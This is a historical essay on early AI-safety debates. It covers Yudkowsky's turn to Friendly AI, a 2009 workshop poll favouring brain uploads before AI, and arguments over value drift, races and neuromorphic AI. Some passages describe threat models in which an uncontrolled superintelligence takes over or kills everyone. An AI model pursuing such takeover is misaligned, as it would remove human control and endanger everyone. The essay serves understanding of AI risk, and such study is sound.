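This memoir was written six years afterwards, but a message to SL4 from 29 December 2004 supports it. In the message, Yudkowsky explained why he had once assumed that superintelligence would be benevolent. While he was growing up, his parents and others repeatedly told him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was untrue of humans, got used to arguing against it, and then applied his conclusion to AI, where it did not hold.

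The same message was a reply to Justin Corwin, who had written about the economic value of AI and set safety aside as a separate subject. Corwin wanted to tell investors what AI was likely to do, and Yudkowsky suggested "Turn the solar system into paperclips." In it he also set out his new position, that someone had to build a Friendly AI before anyone else "hacks together a self-improving thing that goes FOOM", which was the easier task. He could no longer throw promising algorithms at the problem, because he had to know why each one worked. He had also stopped saying that a superintelligence was beyond prediction, and wrote that if he ever started one, it would be because he had made a very strong prediction about its effects.

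His new position had an obvious difficulty, which the AI researcher Shane Legg pointed out in a comment on the 2008 memoir. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, a careful project will probably finish second. Legg added that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss something important. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. That is correct, but it doesn't stop other people from building an unsafe AI. Uploads were a possible solution, since they would already have human values and might hold back the careless projects.

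Bostrom had reached a similar view of goals by 2003, in a paper on the ethics of advanced AI. He argued that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, so its designers, who would choose its original motives, had to make them friendly to humans. He leaned towards building it soon but with great care, because it could protect people from other dangers such as nanotechnology. He discussed uploading mainly as something a friendly superintelligence could offer people afterwards. Bostrom was already thinking about the safest order of inventions, but he was comparing AI with nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky had in 1999.

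### The workshop of 2009

Uploading had become a serious candidate by October 2009, when the Singularity Institute held its annual conference in New York. The programme, *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), opens with a talk by the institute's Anna Salamon, "Shaping the intelligence explosion". Sandberg followed with a technical plan for brain emulation, and the neuroscientist Randal Koene argued that humanity needed it. Jata's notes, typed during the talks and titled *Singularity Summit* (2009), record the claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill everyone.

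A smaller group met for a workshop afterwards, and someone asked whether they would rather have uploads or AI first. Several people later reported the answer:

- Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, an abstract for a 2011 conference, says that in an informal poll the "vast majority" thought brain emulation would be the safer way to reach artificial general intelligence.
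- Shulman wrote on LessWrong that "almost everyone" hoped for uploads first, including Yudkowsky, Hanson, himself and all the Singularity Institute's people. The only exceptions were people who were building general AI and were not working on Friendly AI.
- Another LessWrong comment, apparently by Yudkowsky, says that "literally everyone" wished for uploads first, and calls this the main surprise of the meeting.
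- A third commenter, who had talked at length with Yudkowsky and two other attendees, wrote that every attendee had expressed the wish.

Salamon and Shulman are more likely to be right, because Shulman remembered who had disagreed. The dissenters may have known more about AI than the others, or they may have been reluctant to think badly of their own work.

The poll recorded only what the participants hoped would happen, not what they expected. To the third commenter, they seemed frightened of a hard takeoff rather than enthusiastic about uploads. Still, this hope was a large change for Yudkowsky, who had told den Otter in 1999 that he would rather trust an AI than an upload of himself.

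### The case for uploads first

A few months later, a reader argued on LessWrong for working on brain emulation as a hedge against failure with Friendly AI. The Singularity Institute was then matching donations of up to $100,000. The blog post *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009) says that the offer would end on 28 February 2010 and that donors could choose which research to fund. In a comment on the argument, Shulman mentioned that the offer ended that night and that one of the projects was a comparison of AI and brain emulation.

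The writer compared two worlds. In World A, scientists build an AI that they believe is Friendly, test it as well as they can and connect it to the internet. In World B, they upload a thousand of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. Nothing else can stop the AI in World A if the scientists have made a mistake, whereas in World B hundreds of other uploads can stop a few who turn out to be sociopaths. Ordinary people also understand the danger of giving a sociopath power, but few can judge whether an AI's goals are safe. The writer expected uploads to improve more slowly than an AI, which would leave more time to stop if something went wrong.

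The writer admitted that the worst outcome of uploading could involve more suffering than the worst outcome of AI, because an AI that did not care about people might kill them, while an uploaded sociopath might enjoy torturing them.

Commenters added that psychologists already know a good deal about how humans behave but nothing about how an unknown AI would. One thought that developers would also be less tempted to cut corners with uploading. An AI with badly chosen goals can still work very well as a product, so a company in a race may release it. A badly copied brain is more likely to fail completely, and one that works will have roughly the values of the person it came from. The commenter accepted that slight brain damage might still go unnoticed.

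*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk by Salamon based on joint work with Shulman, set out the fullest version. Salamon argued that a world of uploads would be a temporary stage, like the present one, because if human researchers can design an AI, uploaded ones can do it faster. That stage would end in totalitarian rule, extinction, or a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion. She asked whether passing through it first would improve the odds of a good ending, and thought that it probably would.

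One of her reasons was that uploads could give a leading project more time to work on safety, which each side in a race has a motive to neglect. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before anyone else. If a project with a similar lead ran its uploads a thousand times faster than living people, its researchers would have 4,000 years to think about safety.

This depends on cheap hardware, as she said. Going by the 2025 report's estimate for a mouse, a simple model of one human brain at ordinary speed would fill the memory of 3,500 to 7,000 of the largest graphics chips. If the first uploads ran only twice as fast as living people, a four-year lead would give them eight years of subjective time.

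Salamon's other main reason came from Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The serious idea behind it is that faster computers let people build AI by trial and error, with less understanding. If computers become a thousand times faster, a living programmer can finish in a day an experiment that used to take almost three years, but an upload who has also become a thousand times faster still experiences that day as almost three years. Uploads would thus have plenty of time to think and relatively little computing power to experiment with, which should favour AI based on theory.

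One LessWrong reader objected that programmers who are short of computing power might write cleverer code without understanding goals any better, and that having a good theory of intelligence does not make someone worry about safety. The argument also assumes that uploads do most of the AI research. If living programmers compete with them, those programmers get all the benefit of faster machines.

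### Would uploads keep their values?

Several people objected that an upload would start with human values but might not keep them. Salamon herself warned that once people started to edit brains, the results "can become inhuman fast". On LessWrong, a critic argued that nobody could make uploads much smarter without affecting their values, because nobody understood how brains represent values and so nobody would know what to leave alone. The upload would also have no reason to undo a change, since it would judge the change by its new values, so a series of small edits could leave it with any values at all.

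His opponent replied that human values had always changed, over centuries and within a single life, and that few people regretted it. He argued that a large and varied society of uploads would correct individuals who went too far. He agreed that an AI with exactly the right goals would be better, but doubted that anyone could build one in time. He thought his critic had shown only that uploads might go badly wrong, when what mattered was how likely that was.

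The disagreement is largely about how well a society can correct its members. Suppose each round of editing preserves 99 per cent of an upload's values. After 100 rounds with no correction, 37 per cent remains. If other people notice and reverse nine-tenths of each loss, about 90 per cent remains. But they can do this only while most of them still hold the old values, so everyone editing at once would be much more dangerous than a few people editing while the others watched. Keeping unedited copies for comparison would help, although the edited uploads might come to see them as backward.

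Both sides recognised that even unedited uploads would bring some of the benefit, since they could work quickly on Friendly AI. The critic accepted that this might help, but pointed out that fast researchers could equally well build an unsafe AI, because people had created the danger and uploads would still be people. Preventing that would require someone to control who used the technology, which he thought might be impossible once it spread. Another reader thought there might be time for a well-informed government to take control, because the first uploads would strain the hardware of their day and years could pass before anyone sold them commercially.

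Another objection was that human values are not safe enough to begin with. Power often corrupts people, and natural selection has favoured those who were good at getting it. The post's thousand uploads partly answer this, because they can watch one another. Shulman's superorganisms are a stronger answer, since he thought they could help solve global problems. Salamon imagined running similar tests on a saved person and then giving the copies narrow roles. Their behaviour would be far more predictable than any living official's. But both methods give enormous power to whoever chooses the person and controls the saved copies. Salamon remarked that Big Brother could use them too, and Shulman warned that the superorganisms might override human values.

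This objection was therefore only partly answered, because uploading could prevent a trusted person from changing but was no help in choosing whom to trust.

### Would brain research produce AI first?

The workshop's participants worried more about the research needed for uploading than about the uploads themselves. In the comment that is apparently his, Yudkowsky wrote that he and his colleagues would gladly take accurate uploads if they could get them. But the neuroscience needed for uploading also seemed likely to produce neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's methods without being a copy of anyone. Such an AI would have no human upbringing and no accurate copy of human emotions. He did not see how anyone could develop uploads without developing neuromorphic AI first.

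Shulman separated two questions that others had run together. He agreed that the world would probably be safer if uploads came first, but he was much less sure that speeding up brain emulation was the best use of the next dollar. He gave three reasons:

- Work on safe AI might take decades that nobody could compress. The same might be true of building institutions to govern uploads.
- Knowledge from brain scanning might make powerful AI possible well before uploads. He attributed this view to Legg.
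- If people could see uploads coming a long way off, others would prepare for them. The few who already cared about the long term might do more good by working on a danger that gave less warning.

An example with invented figures shows how much the second reason matters. Suppose the chance of a good future is 60 per cent if uploads come first, 20 per cent if neuromorphic AI does, and 30 per cent if some other kind of AI does.

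| | Uploads first | Neuromorphic AI first | Other AI first | Chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra money for brain research | 10% | 10% | 80% | 32% |
| Extra money helps both equally | 20% | 20% | 60% | 34% |
| Extra money mostly helps neuromorphic AI | 15% | 30% | 55% | 31.5% |

In the last row, uploads are more likely but the future is slightly worse. With these figures, the money helps only if it adds less than three percentage points to the chance of neuromorphic AI for every point it adds to the chance of uploads, a ratio nobody in 2010 could estimate.

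Some people looked for research that would advance uploading without also advancing AI. One LessWrong writer suggested funding better brain scanning but not better models of neurons, since scans are of little use to AI designers. Salamon was less hopeful. She divided the work into hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and thought all three would speed up brain-like AI as well. She expected the bottleneck to be computational neuroscience, which is also the most useful of the three to AI designers.

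Another reader described how uploads might still come first. In this scenario, researchers run a copy of a small mammal's one-gram brain at a thousandth of its natural speed. A human brain at full speed would need about a million times as much computing power. The military sees the potential and spends billions. If engineers could then make the program far more efficient, human uploads might follow within a few years, before AI designers had time to learn from the research. The reader thought that with faster computers alone, the millionfold increase would take two decades. That estimate assumes computing power doubles every year, since a million is about twenty doublings. If it doubled every two years, the increase would take forty years, and AI designers would have ample time.

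*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the objection as a dilemma: either a partial understanding of the brain is not powerful, and has not brought uploads much closer, or it is powerful, and AI developers will use it. The post defines brain emulation research as work towards reproducing the algorithms behind human intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to copy a brain without finding those algorithms, and a project that succeeded would avoid the dilemma. But researchers have so far had to fill the gaps in their maps with knowledge of what a circuit does, so avoiding the dilemma looks harder than it did in 2008.

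Yudkowsky and Shulman worried that brain research would bring powerful AI sooner. That objection has also weakened because companies have since built powerful AI without detailed models of the brain, so brain research can no longer start the race to build it. Brain research could still make AI more dangerous, for instance by revealing how people learn so much from so few examples.

Other critics thought the discussion was pointless because AI would arrive long before uploads. One compared brain emulation to copying a bird to fly, which few people bothered with once aeroplanes worked. Another argued that anyone with enough hardware to run an upload could use it for cheap AI experiments. Both were right that AI would come first, but the workshop participants had mostly said what they hoped for, and it can be reasonable to hope for something unlikely.

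### From the lists to AI safety

The people who argued about this also built some of the first institutions for AI safety. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) describes fifteen LessWrong readers who spent the previous summer in a big house in Santa Clara working on projects to reduce the risk of human extinction, and she invites more people to come. A subscriber forwarded her invitation to SL4 on 1 December 2009, so for a while people used the old list to recruit for the new organisations. Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in the comments of Overcoming Bias, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. Chalmers's talk at the 2009 conference grew into his journal article on the Singularity.

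Bostrom brought much of the argument to a wider public in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. That September, the researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book and devoted one week to the choice between AI and uploads. Her post for that week, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (KatjaGrace, 2014), drew 139 comments. Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback, took part in the discussion.

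Three ideas carried over from the lists to the new field. The first was that an AI's goals are a separate problem from its intelligence, a point Yudkowsky had made to Reeves in 2000. Salamon argued more generally in her talk that a more intelligent mind can rearrange the world more thoroughly to suit its goals, and that most ways of rearranging it that thoroughly would kill people.

The fear of races also persisted. Yudkowsky had used it in 1999 as a reason to hurry, but by the time of Salamon's talk it had become a reason to look for ways to slow down or coordinate. A LessWrong essay applied this to uploads, arguing that governments could delay them by regulating chip factories, which are too expensive and exposed to hide from a hostile state. The essay's aim was the opposite of what the workshop had wanted, but uploads and AI need the same chips, so its argument works equally well as a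 plan for slowing AI.

The third idea was that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Writers on AI safety call this "differential technological development". Yudkowsky's 1999 table of dates was an early, rather crude attempt at it, and the selective support he recommended in 2001 was another.

Uploading largely ceased to be the expected route to superhuman intelligence, though Hanson was the main exception. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post written while he was working on his book about uploads, he estimated that they would arrive within roughly a century. He thought they would come before human-level AI of the usual kind even if they took many centuries. Most of the others had never been so sure that uploads would come first, and the success of trained networks convinced them that AI would.

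Yudkowsky's hope of building an AI entirely from algorithms its makers understood also went unfulfilled. Companies adopted trained networks because they worked, years before anyone could explain much of what happened inside them. None of those companies was ready to begin building an AI by the standard he set in December 2004.

### Uploading and enhancement return as safety plans

As AI improved, some people returned to the idea of uploading as a way to catch up with it. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) describes a meeting where Sandberg and Koene both gave keynotes, fourteen years after they had spoken one after the other in New York. Sandberg asked whether AI and brain emulation were a perfect match or a race between a hare and a tortoise, or whether emulation would come too late.

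At that meeting, David Dalrymple ("davidad"), who had once planned to model the worm's nervous system, presented a plan for a very large and fast uploading project. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a LessWrong dialogue about the plan, included Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The organiser called the proposal "huge if true" and was surprised that so few people knew of it. The participants discussed at length how to map a brain, but one reader complained that everybody was assuming someone could run the uploads afterwards. The estimate of several thousand chips per person suggests the complaint was fair, at least for a plan that needs many fast researchers.

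Supporters of such plans now compare uploading directly with the problem of giving an AI the right goals. *Digital people could make AI safer*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uploads would be more powerful than living people but would keep human values, so others could trust their judgement as much as any human's. The objection about power and corruption shows that this is a modest standard, but nobody knows how to meet even that with a superhuman AI.

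On LessWrong, a supporter of uploading and a sceptic discussed a further difference between the routes. To give an AI the right goals, someone may first have to decide what human values really are, or what they would become after long reflection. The sceptic did not think philosophers could settle such questions in time, and did not want any safety plan to depend on a particular answer. The supporter replied that his plan did not. Once the immediate danger had passed, the uploads would have plenty of time, and some might eventually work out what they valued or build an AI that could. If none ever did, he thought, the problem was probably hopeless on any plan. This is a real advantage of uploads, because a copied person can act sensibly without a theory of ethics. But it depends on the uploads' values not drifting while they think, which was the unresolved question of 2010.

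Yudkowsky has returned to the route he turned down in 1999. He now wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and supports making people more intelligent in the meantime, in the hope that they can solve the problem. He had never lost interest in human enhancement. In a message of 9 December 2002, quoted by a reader of his 2008 memoir, he said he would like to see organisations pursue it, and would give them all his ideas if someone found at least $100 million a year and a way past the legal obstacles. He worked on AI because nobody was offering the money and computers kept getting faster.

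Enhancement avoids some of the objections to uploading. Choosing among embryos using genetic statistics reveals nothing about the brain's algorithms, so AI developers would gain little from the research. An enhanced person also grows up among other people and cannot be copied a million times. The genetic changes would still have to meet the challenge in Algernon's Law, and Vinge's fear of a sinister elite applies as much as it did in 1993.

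The main obstacle is still the delay that Yudkowsky pointed out to Bradbury, because a halt to AI removes the deadline only while it lasts. If he was right that an enhanced child would need about fifteen years to reach peak productivity, governments would have to enforce the halt for at least that long after somebody found a working method, plus however long the enhanced researchers needed. Leitl's plan to hold back AI until uploads were ready had the same weakness.
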